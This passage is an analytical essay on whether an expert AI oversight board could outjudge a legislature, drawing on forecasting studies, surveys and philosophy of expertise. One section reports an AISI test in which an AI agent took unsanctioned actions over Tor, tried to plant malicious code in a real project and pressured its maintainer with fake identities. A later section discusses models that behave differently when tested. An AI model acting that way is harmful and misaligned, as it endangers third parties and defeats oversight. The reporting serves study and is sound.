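A computer had already checked the proofs, so the panel could concentrate on what they meant for codes in use. The new attack has an advantage only when certain mathematical structures in a code are very large, and they are small in the current US standards. The panel estimated that breaking even the weakest version of those standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with over 300 digits. It therefore advised everyone to keep moving to the new codes. Ryan (2026), writing for the security firm Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the results do not break lattice cryptography.

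Very few legislators could have made this estimate, but all of them could read the panel's conclusion in a few minutes. The panel had no power over anyone and did not need any to do this work.

Some of the panel's advice goes beyond present facts. The panel forecasts that researchers will soon improve the attack, and it wants standards bodies to approve codes based on other designs "even at some cost in efficiency". Cryptographers know best how much slower those codes would be, but the people who would have to use them may have their own view of how much speed to give up for extra security.

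Experts are better at confirming a weakness than at finding one. HAWK, a scheme for signing digital documents, had been open to attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review, according to the industry newsletter Qtonic Quantum. Then researchers using another Claude model found an attack that significantly weakens it, which they describe in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK's designers received the attack in June 2026 and withdrew the scheme within 17 hours of the attack's publication in July.

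An evaluator who gets an AI model to produce working instructions for a pathogen has shown that the model can do it, but an evaluator who can't get them may just not have found the right approach. Experts can therefore make a stronger case for blocking a model that has failed a safety test than for declaring a model safe because it has passed.

Evaluators can also test whether a safeguard works. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, studied the effect of leaving dangerous material out of the training data for protein models whose weights anyone can download. In October 2026 it reported that this safeguard works, but that further training might undo it. A legislature deciding whether to allow these models to be published would need this evidence, which it could not get through debate.

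### An error by a public expert body

AISI made a serious mistake of its own in July 2026. It had given seven models internet access while testing how well they could hack into a simulated network. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and had created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

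UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and an OpenAI model took the other two. The activity began on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. AISI ended all the runs within about an hour of the alert, and its investigation found no resulting harm.

AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters because it wanted to see the most that the models could do. It admits that it accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had no dedicated system for monitoring the tests as they ran. In some runs, a faulty instruction also led the agent to treat the task as impossible to solve within the rules.

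An oversight body would likewise have to judge whether the precautions in other people's projects are good enough for the models involved. AISI's staff are among the best-qualified people in the world to do this, and they misjudged their own project. But AISI published its errors within about a week of finding them, planned an outside review by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and tightened its controls. Because AISI is part of a government department, ministers could have imposed changes if it had refused to make them, which they could not do to a body protected by a constitution.

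AISI then investigated why the model had behaved this way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated repeats of the test, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were not real. It frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people.

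Anthropic and another organisation investigated separately. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training has improved or because the models are more aware of being tested. The two expert teams could not agree on this even though the models already exist and both teams had access to them.

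### Forecasts of progress and catastrophe

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most superforecasters had earned the title by finishing in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in one year of an earlier tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

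Participants tried to persuade each other but hardly changed their minds about AI. Three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of the 172 questions that could be scored by then, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025). The table shows some of the scored AI questions alongside the two groups' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

| Event | Experts on the subject | Superforecasters |
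|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 (it did) | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| AI scores as high as it did by mid-2025 on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI scores as high as it did by mid-2025 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2.1% |
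| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more. Experts may expect too much of whatever they study, so their better forecasts on AI do not show that they are also closer to the truth about catastrophe. Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on green technology. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

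The institute also found that, for every long-term danger it examined, the correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and the size of their risk estimates was close to zero. That leaves an oversight body without an obvious way to choose its forecasters. The choice could decide a case, because only the experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction exceeds a 1 per cent limit.

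Waiting until 2100 would not settle which group was right either. The experts' median forecast was a 97 per cent chance that humanity would survive AI until then, and the superforecasters' was 99.62 per cent. If someone in 2022 thought the two medians equally likely to be right, and humanity then survived, their confidence in the experts' figure should fall only from 50 per cent to 0.97/(0.97 + 0.9962), or about 49.3 per cent.

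The scoring gives some support to expertise in general. Experts and superforecasters did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Taking the median of many forecasts also improved accuracy considerably, which favours a panel over a single adviser. However, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the existing trend. Even the median forecast did not clearly beat extending the trend, which a legislature can do without an expert board. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, so the rules would give no warning of an unprecedented catastrophe.

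AI's progress has also surprised biosecurity experts. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters. Most of the experts had not expected AI to match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until 2030 or later, but it had already done so in early 2025. They thought such abilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely.

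Overestimates of AI's effects are also common. In a 2025 McKinsey survey, 32 per cent of businesses expected AI to reduce their workforce, but only 14 per cent reported a reduction a year later (*AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, McKinsey, 2026). Managers are not AI experts, but they were forecasting decisions they would partly make themselves.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives its latest results on long-term progress, based on answers from April and May. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100.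 Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance of its happening by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters gave a slightly earlier median of 2047.

A date range that wide is honest, but it gives a board little help in deciding whether a law is urgent. The survey's near-term forecasts were soon out of date. METR measures models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest tasks that a model could complete 80 per cent of the time would take a human expert 1.5 hours, and the median expert surveyed expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

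Forecasters also change their minds together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks the published predictions of several well-known forecasters. Almost all who revised their predictions during 2025 moved AGI further into the future, but everyone who revised theirs between January and April 2026 moved it closer. Good forecasters should revise their predictions, but a board that had struck down a law in 2025 because of its members' forecasts might have abandoned those forecasts within months, when the legislature could no longer rely on the law.

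### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey of AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues, collected answers in autumn 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It covers more of the field than the tournament does, although about 85 per cent of those contacted did not reply.

Respondents gave a median 5 per cent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently and severely disempowered. The mean was about 16 per cent, because some gave very high figures. A body whose members disagreed widely would have to choose between the median and the mean. If five members put the danger at 1, 1, 5, 10 and 63 per cent, the median of 5 per cent would be within a 10 per cent limit, but the mean of 16 per cent would exceed it.

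Small changes in wording had large effects. When the question described the cause as humans' inability to control advanced AI, the median rose to 10 per cent. This wording should, if anything, have lowered the estimate, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. The team also asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median answer was 2047. It asked others when every occupation would become fully automatable, and their median answer was 2116, even though an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks.

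The way people express a probability may matter even more. In a survey of college graduates connected with the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 was about 2 per cent when people answered in percentages, and about 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. Those respondents were not AI experts, and trained forecasters might be steadier. But a charter that set a numerical limit would require people to tell a danger of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 100,000, and nobody has much practice at that.

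Even specialists in surveys can misread the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's first report on its standing expert panel drew criticism for how it presented a question about three scenarios for AI in 2030. The question asked what share of the panel would eventually say that each scenario best matched events, but the report presented the answers as the chance that each scenario would happen. An expert who is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 25 per cent for the rapid scenario even though she thinks it has no chance of happening. The institute corrected the report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

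Many AI researchers have also not studied the dangers that an oversight body would assess. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 study, and only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all seek resources or resist being switched off, because doing so would help them achieve almost any goal. The experts who knew least about such ideas tended to worry least. Learning about these ideas may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to read about them.

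### Where insiders and the public disagree

Judgement about trade-offs is harder to study because no later event shows which answer was right. Researchers can still compare the views of experts and the public, and try to explain why they differ. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,980 US adults with 1,334 Anthropic employees. The table combines its results with those of the standing expert panel.

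| Belief | Public | Experts or insiders | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% (Anthropic staff) | Sacher and colleagues |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% | Over half (Anthropic staff) | Sacher and colleagues |
| AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 42% | 57.5% (AI experts) | Forecasting Research Institute |
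| AI will make people better at solving problems | 48.6% | 72.7% (AI experts) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 66.7% | 68.4% (AI experts) | Forecasting Research Institute |

Anthropic's staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and to a similar degree. So the two groups seem to have similar ideas about how AI affects jobs, but very different expectations of how fast it will improve.

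Those expectations may come from knowledge, since staff use the newest models every day and some see them before release. But people who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to join an AI company, where they have colleagues who agree with them and perhaps shares in the business. The survey cannot separate these explanations. The answers about people's own work are also hard to compare, because a programmer and a nurse could give very different answers and both be right.

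These findings don't show how much danger either group would accept, though the answers about relationships give a hint. Experts and the public were almost equally pessimistic about AI's effect on relationships, yet experts were more positive about AI overall. Experts may care less about relationships, or they may expect larger benefits elsewhere, such as in solving problems. To find out, researchers could describe the same imaginary model to both groups, with a stated chance of disaster and a stated medical benefit, and ask whether to release it. If people accepted the figures, any remaining difference could not come from different beliefs about the facts.

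Other surveys suggest that experts' judgements about AI partly reflect their values. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 1,000 US experts, 63 per cent of the men but only 36 per cent of the women expected AI to be good for the country over the next 20 years. All of them worked on AI, so differences in technical knowledge alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A board's view of AI's benefits could therefore depend on whom its founders appointed, even if every member was well qualified.

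The public also worries about things that technical tests do not measure. In a US poll reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 64 per cent agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Bull (2026) puts the share who think so at 64 per cent. Someone could agree with the experts about every danger and still think AI is developing too fast because they would rather live in a society that changes more slowly, and a board of scientists would have no grounds for calling that preference a mistake.

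### What legislators know about AI

Studies of legislators mostly measure how informed legislators feel or what gets their attention, so these studies do not show how legislators would score against experts on questions about AI. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local US policymakers in 2022 and 2023, and many said they felt unprepared and too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Most still supported government oversight of AI. Local officials have much smaller staffs than members of Congress, so their answers probably understate how prepared and informed a national legislature is.

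In a 2017 survey of senior congressional staff by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices, only 24 per cent were very satisfied with Congress's access to high-quality, non-partisan expertise. Only 6 per cent were very satisfied with the time and resources that members had to understand and debate legislation. The second figure is more worrying for anyone who thinks advice is enough, because a good report does not help a member who has no time to read it.

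Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI policy. Some emails contained a story about a person affected by AI, some contained expert information, and some contained a general message. Legislators were about equally likely to engage with the story and the expert information, and more likely to engage with either than with the general message. This is mildly encouraging, since legislators were not put off by technical material, but opening an email or registering for an event does not show that they understood the subject.

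Average knowledge matters less in a legislature than in an exam, because members specialise and their colleagues often follow their lead. Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence. A legislature with a few such members can question an evaluator's report competently if the others trust them. It would still know far less than AISI about how to test a model. An expert body has a real advantage in judging present facts, but a much smaller one in forecasting, because experts' forecasts have been little better than extending a trend line.

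### Experts' ties to AI companies

Many AI experts work for developers or own shares in them, and experts at universities are not always independent either. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla reported in 2021 that large technology companies had funded more than half of the AI professors they studied at four leading North American universities.

Evidence from medicine suggests that the kind of financial tie matters. Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined more than 15,000 votes by members of the US Food and Drug Administration's drug advisory committees. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review voted for it about 63 per cent of the time, compared with about 52 per cent for members without ties. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. If AI is similar, a board member with shares in a single developer is a bigger problem than one who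 has advised the whole industry. But several developers may share an interest in defeating a safety law, in which case ties to all of them would not cancel out.

In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 43 per cent trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20 per cent who trusted the federal government and 15 per cent who trusted AI companies. However, a board that needed experience of the newest models might struggle to find members whom the public would regard as independent.

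Money can also influence people who warn about AI. Open Philanthropy, a funder worried about catastrophic risks from AI, has funded much of the research on those risks, including work by the Forecasting Research Institute. But financial interest cannot explain all of the experts' optimism about progress, because superforecasters, who are less likely to work in the industry, now expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts do.

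Insiders such as Amodei have also called for limits on their own industry. A company's warnings are more believable when it calls for the government to have the power to block models, because its own models could be blocked. But such calls can also serve the company's interests, which makes them weaker evidence. A large developer can afford compliance costs that might drive a small competitor out of business, and warning that a product is dangerous also advertises how powerful it is.

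Warnings that cost the speaker money are easier to believe. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, worried that it would not act responsibly as AI grew more powerful. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected refusing to cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares or enforce the agreements. Until then, anyone judging the company by its former staff's public statements would have missed the views of those who had signed.

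## Whether better judgement could be demonstrated to those overruled

Suppose a board of AI scientists overturns a law because it claims to understand the danger better than the legislature. Legislators who could check that claim would have little need for the board, but the rest would have to certify expertise they lack. Socrates raises the same problem in Plato's *Charmides* when he asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Asking other experts doesn't solve it, because someone then has to choose those experts.

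A legislature comparing a board's judgement with its own also has a stake in the result, unlike a patient choosing between two doctors, who just wants the better one. Voters asked to approve a constitution that creates the board would be less partial, but most would know even less about AI.

### How outsiders can choose between experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can reasonably prefer one of two disagreeing experts without first becoming an expert. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

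A layperson cannot check much of an expert's argument. But if one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, she may infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman warns against relying on fluency, since a well-coached witness can sound better informed than she is. Courts are fairly good at showing how well each side answers objections, because judges publish their reasons and dissenters publish replies. In a close case, though, both sides usually answer each other competently, so the reader still cannot tell who is right. An AI oversight body could publish its exchanges with a developer's scientists, except where the evidence would help someone build a weapon.

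Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they copy each other. According to Goldman, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose an evaluator is four times as likely to call a dangerous model dangerous as to call a safe one dangerous. If a second, equally good evaluator runs separate tests and agrees, the evidence favours danger by 16 to 1. If the second evaluator instead goes along with the first 80 per cent of the time, whether the first is right or wrong, the evidence still favours danger by only 4 to 1. Judges copy each other by design because they follow precedent, and AI evaluators who use the same tests may do so unintentionally.

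Credentials depend on agreement too, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered what the examiners believe. A judge's career shows skill with legal texts, but not skill at weighing one right against another. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone can build models, but Field's survey suggests it doesn't show that they have studied the dangers of AI.

Outsiders can often discover an expert's interests more easily than they can assess her arguments. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Judged by their interests, judges with life tenure look more trustworthy than AI experts who own shares in a developer. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect. Goldman's example is a research community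 that habitually exaggerates its evidence to attract funding. People could suspect both developers' scientists and researchers who study catastrophe of doing this.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Almost nobody can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, even people who cannot follow her methods have good reason to think she knows something they do not. Similarly, a driver can tell that a mechanic has fixed the car without knowing how to repair it.

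AI evaluators can build a track record by making claims about present facts that legislators can check. If they report that a model can break into a certain type of computer, legislators can watch it do so. A constitutional court can hardly build such a record, because no later event reveals whether a law violated a right. Only the factual claims in its opinions, such as the voter registration figures in *Shelby County*, can be checked in this way.

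Goldman adds that experts who have demonstrated a skill can vouch for the people they train, so a body does not need to test every member separately. But these experts can vouch only for that skill. For example, an evaluator with an excellent record of finding models' hidden abilities has not shown that she can forecast how people will use those abilities.

### Anderson's case for trusting laypeople

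*Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011), argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can judge which scientists to trust. Her criteria are whether the scientists have the relevant expertise, are honest, and respond to evidence against their views. She ranks expertise from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, up to the leaders of the field. People can spot an evasive answer even on a subject they do not understand. If someone claims that no fossils link one species to another, a palaeontologist might respond by listing a series that leads to modern whales. A listener who then hears the first person merely repeat the claim can tell that something is wrong without knowing any biology.

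Anderson applies these criteria to climate change, using only what a simple web search turns up. One survey found that 97 per cent of climatologists who actively publish on climate change thought human activity contributed significantly to it. A petition against this view was said to have more than 31,000 signatures. But when *Scientific American* sampled 30 signatories who said they had doctorates in climate science, it found only one active researcher.

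Anderson concedes that many people do not use this ability. In 2010, 48 per cent of Americans thought claims about the seriousness of global warming were exaggerated, up from 30 per cent in 2006. She cites an experiment in which people read statements attributed to authors with strong academic credentials. When the author called global warming a high risk, 89 per cent of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted the author as a trustworthy expert, but only 23 per cent of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the author called it a low risk, the figures were 51 and 86 per cent. Legislators who want rapid AI development might similarly lose faith in a board's credentials once it blocked a model.

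Anderson's criteria also help an AI body less with forecasts than with present facts. She advises laypeople to accept a consensus of trustworthy experts, but to suspend judgement until there is one. Legislators who followed this advice would accept a finding that several teams of evaluators had reproduced, but they would suspend judgement on the probability of catastrophe, because the experts' estimates are far apart. The body could not then argue that their own good sense gives them a reason to defer to its estimate.

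### How long a track record must be

Even where events do settle the questions, a useful advantage can take a long time to show. Suppose a body answers 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and a legislature answers 60 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, a test should have only a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference between two equally good institutions (5 per cent significance) and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the real difference (80 per cent power). The number of independent questions that each institution must answer is

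n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

where a and b are the two success rates and p is their average. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.6, the answer is about 356.

| Body is right | Legislature is right | Questions each must answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 32 |
| 80% | 60% | 82 |
| 70% | 60% | 356 |
| 65% | 60% | About 1,470 |

The US Supreme Court decides around 60 cases a year after full argument, so a test of 356 cases would take about six years, even if someone knew the right answers. A test with 38 questions, the number scored in the 2022 forecasting tournament, would reliably detect only a gap of at least about 28 percentage points, such as 88 per cent against 60.

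Fewer questions may be enough if both institutions answer the same ones, because only the questions they disagree on can show which is more accurate. Suppose they disagree on 20 per cent of the questions and the body is right on three-quarters of those. Its overall accuracy is still 10 percentage points higher, but about 155 shared questions would be enough to detect the difference.

### Records of rare disasters

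The main reason for giving an AI body power over legislation is to prevent catastrophes, and no track record of reasonable length can show who forecasts them better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in the next decade and another gives 1 per cent. If no catastrophe occurs, the first gave that outcome a 90 per cent chance and the second 99 per cent, so the evidence favours the second by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. If both repeated their estimates every ten years, it would take 32 decades without a catastrophe for that ratio to pass 20 to 1.

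If one forecaster rates a catastrophe ten times as likely as another does, its occurrence would favour the first by 10 to 1, but too late to be of use. A board that greatly exaggerates the danger, or a legislature that greatly underestimates it, could therefore look as credible as an accurate forecaster for centuries.

Forecasts of nearer events can help if the two sides disagree about those events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things: a model gains a dangerous ability, someone gets round its safeguards, and the resulting attack spreads out of control. One forecaster gives these steps chances of 50, 40 and 50 per cent, which multiply to 10 per cent. The other gives 50, 40 and 5 per cent, which multiply to 1 per cent. They agree on the two steps that people could observe beforehand, so testing models and safeguards would not show which of them is right. If they had disagreed about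 the second step instead, a few months of trying to break the safeguards might have settled most of the argument.

Nuclear regulators do use warning signs in this way. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has studied reactor incidents to estimate how close each came to damaging the core. This is possible because engineers know enough about how reactors fail to work out what would have happened if, for example, a backup pump had also broken. Nobody has a comparably well-tested account of how an AI incident would turn into a catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to how much long-term danger they expected, so although short-term scores can identify careless forecasters, they have not yet shown whether the high or the low estimates of catastrophe are closer to the truth.

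### Kantrowitz's science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wanted to settle scientific disputes in public without asking politicians to judge the science. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) traces the idea to a 1967 article in which Kantrowitz proposed separating the scientific part of a decision from its moral and political parts, separating judges from advocates, and publishing the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a permanent group of scientific judges.

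The Ford administration set up a task force, chaired by Kantrowitz, to develop the plan. The task force's *Science Court Experiment* (1976) describes a public hearing where scientists on each side would argue their case under a neutral referee, before judges who were experts in neighbouring fields. Factual claims that the other side did not challenge would stand, and the judges would give opinions on the rest. Kantrowitz insisted that the court should not recommend policies, so it would have had no power to override anyone, but it would have given legislators a public test of competing experts.

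About 250 people attended a meeting on the proposal in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976, and by January 1977 the leaders of major scientific societies had endorsed an experiment. Within days Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president. Mazur (1993), a member of the task force, recalls in *The Science Court* that the new White House was not hostile but had other priorities, and that the plans for a large trial faded.

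Critics had also attacked the design. The physicist Barry Casper argued that choosing which factual questions matter is itself a value judgement. Others doubted that anyone could understand a dispute well enough to judge it without already having taken a side. Some feared that a "supreme court" of science would make its opinions look final and discourage dissent.

In March 1977, as Minnesota farmers fought a high-voltage power line that two utilities planned to run across their fields, Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court on its health and safety effects. Physics Today's *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects* reports that the utilities accepted this scope. The farmers also wanted the court to consider whether the state needed the line and whether it should be able to take their land, with the governor as judge. Perpich refused, and the court never met. Casper and the political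 scientist Paul Wellstone, who interviewed protesters, concluded that health had never been their main concern. A body that ruled only on an AI model's dangers would likewise not address objections to the pace of change or the power of developers.

The US Department of Energy used a similar procedure more successfully in 1977 to compare eleven fusion reactor designs. Advocates defended each design, critics looked for weaknesses, and a panel scored it. Some critics changed their minds when the advocates produced convincing evidence. But the department controlled the research budget and could impose the procedure, as Kantrowitz pointed out, while the governor could not compel the farmers or the utilities to take part.

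Mazur and Kantrowitz also ran several small trials at universities. Mazur found it easy in practice to separate factual questions from policy. When he asked scientists on both sides of a New York power line dispute to exchange lists of claims, some of their disagreements disappeared once they had worded the claims more carefully. Nobody could settle the few that remained in such trials with existing data, so Mazur concluded that the court did not need judges and that a referee could help the two sides list where they agreed and disagreed. If disputes about AI forecasts are similar, an expert board with the power to decide them would often have to choose between answers without enough evidence to tell which is right.

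Mazur also noticed that the side losing the policy fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be persuaded, apparently because it had nothing to gain. This matters for any attempt to compare a board with a legislature, because a legislature that already has the final say is in the winning position.

### Pamuk's citizen jury

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk revived the science court in *Politics and Expertise* (2021) but replaced the scientific judges with a jury of randomly selected citizens. Pamuk rejects the strict division between facts and values, and writes on Page 99 Test (2022) that the original court was "an elitist and technocratic institution". In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), Pamuk says the jury would consider a policy question with two clear sides, such as whether to impose a strict lockdown during an epidemic.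 Scientists for each side would question one another before the jurors, who would then choose between the two policies. Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024) notes that the jury's advice would not be binding.

Pamuk wants the public to see experts disagree. In early 2020, American health officials unanimously told people not to wear masks while scientists debated the evidence among themselves. Pamuk thinks this false unanimity made people distrust the advice when it changed in April. Open disagreement might also reduce trust, but it would show people how far experts disagree. An AI board that published its members' separate estimates would give legislators the same kind of information.

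Like legislators, the jurors would have to choose between experts as laypeople. Pamuk accepts that they would need a better grasp of science than many citizens have now, though not a doctorate. *Judging the Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that many jurors would arrive with opinions already formed, and that legislators could ignore the verdict. The jury's choice would also mix judgements about facts and values, so it could not show which experts knew more, though it might show legislators what informed citizens would accept.

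### A sealed test

An oversight board could demonstrate its judgement more directly on questions that events will soon settle. It would begin as a purely advisory body and, for two or three years, answer the same questions as a legislative committee. The committee could use its staff and call witnesses, because legislatures normally learn about technical subjects that way. Both would have the same access to AI models and the same deadline.

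An outside group, such as a national academy of sciences, would write a large pool of questions and draw from it at random, so that neither side could choose them. They might include whether a new model will complete a particular hacking exercise, whether outside researchers will defeat its safeguards within 30 days, or whether a second laboratory will reproduce a developer's safety result. Each side would deposit its probabilities with a court registry before anyone knew the outcomes.

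The Brier score is a standard way to mark such answers. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so lower scores are better and confident mistakes raise the score the most. The comparison should also include a simple rule that extends recent trends, since most forecasters have struggled to beat one.

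After sealing its first answers, the committee would read the board's report and answer again. Suppose the board averages 0.15 and the committee averages 0.22 on its own. If the committee improves to 0.15 after reading the report, the board knows more but can pass that knowledge on through advice alone. If the committee stays at 0.22, legislators are failing to use good advice, and the case for giving the board more power is stronger.

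At ten questions a month, a test of 155 questions would take about 16 months. But several questions might concern the same model, and someone who misjudges one is more likely to misjudge the others. If the questions came in groups of five and errors within a group had a correlation of 0.2, the test would need about 280 questions and take more than two years, by which time the models would have changed a great deal.

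Someone would also have to persuade the legislature to compete. A party with enough votes to block the constitutional amendment could demand the test as a condition of its support. The two sides would need to agree on a passing score beforehand, or the loser could dispute the standard.

A clear win for the board would leave a good deal untested:

- **Trade-offs.** No outcome shows whether a medical advance is worth a small risk of disaster, so the board could not demonstrate better judgement about that.
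- **Rare disasters.** The questions have to resolve within months, so a good score says little about one-in-a-hundred dangers.
- **Pressure.** No donor or voter cares how a committee answers a sealed question. A committee might forecast well and the full chamber still vote the other way, and a board that answers honestly as an adviser might change once developers had reason to lobby it.
- **Future members.** The score belongs to the people who took the test, and a constitution would give power to their successors.

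And if Estlund is right, even a perfect score would not by itself entitle the board to overrule anyone.

### When the overseers cannot evaluate the models

An AI board must judge systems that may eventually outperform it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimate government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. Rost's main case is a hypothetical superintelligent AI with limited constitutional powers. Citizens might be unable to follow its reasoning even if they could see all of it. Raz's test of authority allows people to rely on results instead, but a system that understood them much better than they understood it could influence the measures they used to judge its results.

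Rost compares AI oversight bodies with central banks. Legislators can read a central bank's published minutes, question its officials and replace its leaders, and if one of these checks is weak, another can make up for it. But all three depend on legislators being able to tell whether the bank is doing well, so all three would fail if legislators lost that ability.

A board of human scientists is much closer to a central bank than to a superintelligence. With good staff, legislators could follow its reasoning and score its predictions, so Rost's argument does not show that a legislature could never assess such a board. The argument does raise doubt about whether the board could understand the AI systems it oversees, because Rost expects similar failures wherever the gap between AI systems and their overseers grows faster than the tools for understanding those systems improve. Rost (2026)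 points out in a companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, that when models behave differently under evaluation, access to their weights and training logs does not solve the problem. The paper's wider finding, that oversight comes under more strain as models become more capable, is tentative because it depends on one analyst's ratings of six cases, and Rost acknowledges that the most capable models also happen to have some of the weakest oversight institutions.

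The board only has to do better than the legislature to claim superior judgement, but models that hide their abilities could remove most of its lead. Suppose the board recognises 90 per cent of ordinary dangerous models and the legislature 60 per cent, while each recognises only 10 per cent of those that behave well because they have detected a test. If no dangerous models do this, the board leads by 30 points. If half do, it leads by 15. If nine in ten do, it leads by only 3, with 18 per cent against 15, and detecting that gap would take about 2,400 dangerous models. At that point neither institution can tell which models are safe, and the decision is mostly about how much risk to accept without knowing.

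People can sometimes check work they could not have done themselves. The cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's attack did not have to find or even verify the proofs, because a computer had done so. The board could keep its advantage on questions whose answers can be checked this way, but no proof checker can yet confirm that a model will behave after release as it did in testing.

The board might use other AI systems to examine the models, but a legislature could consult the same systems. To maintain that it judges better, the board would have to be better at recognising when those systems are wrong. Like the legislators it wanted to overrule, it would then have to judge the reliability of advice based on more knowledge than it has.
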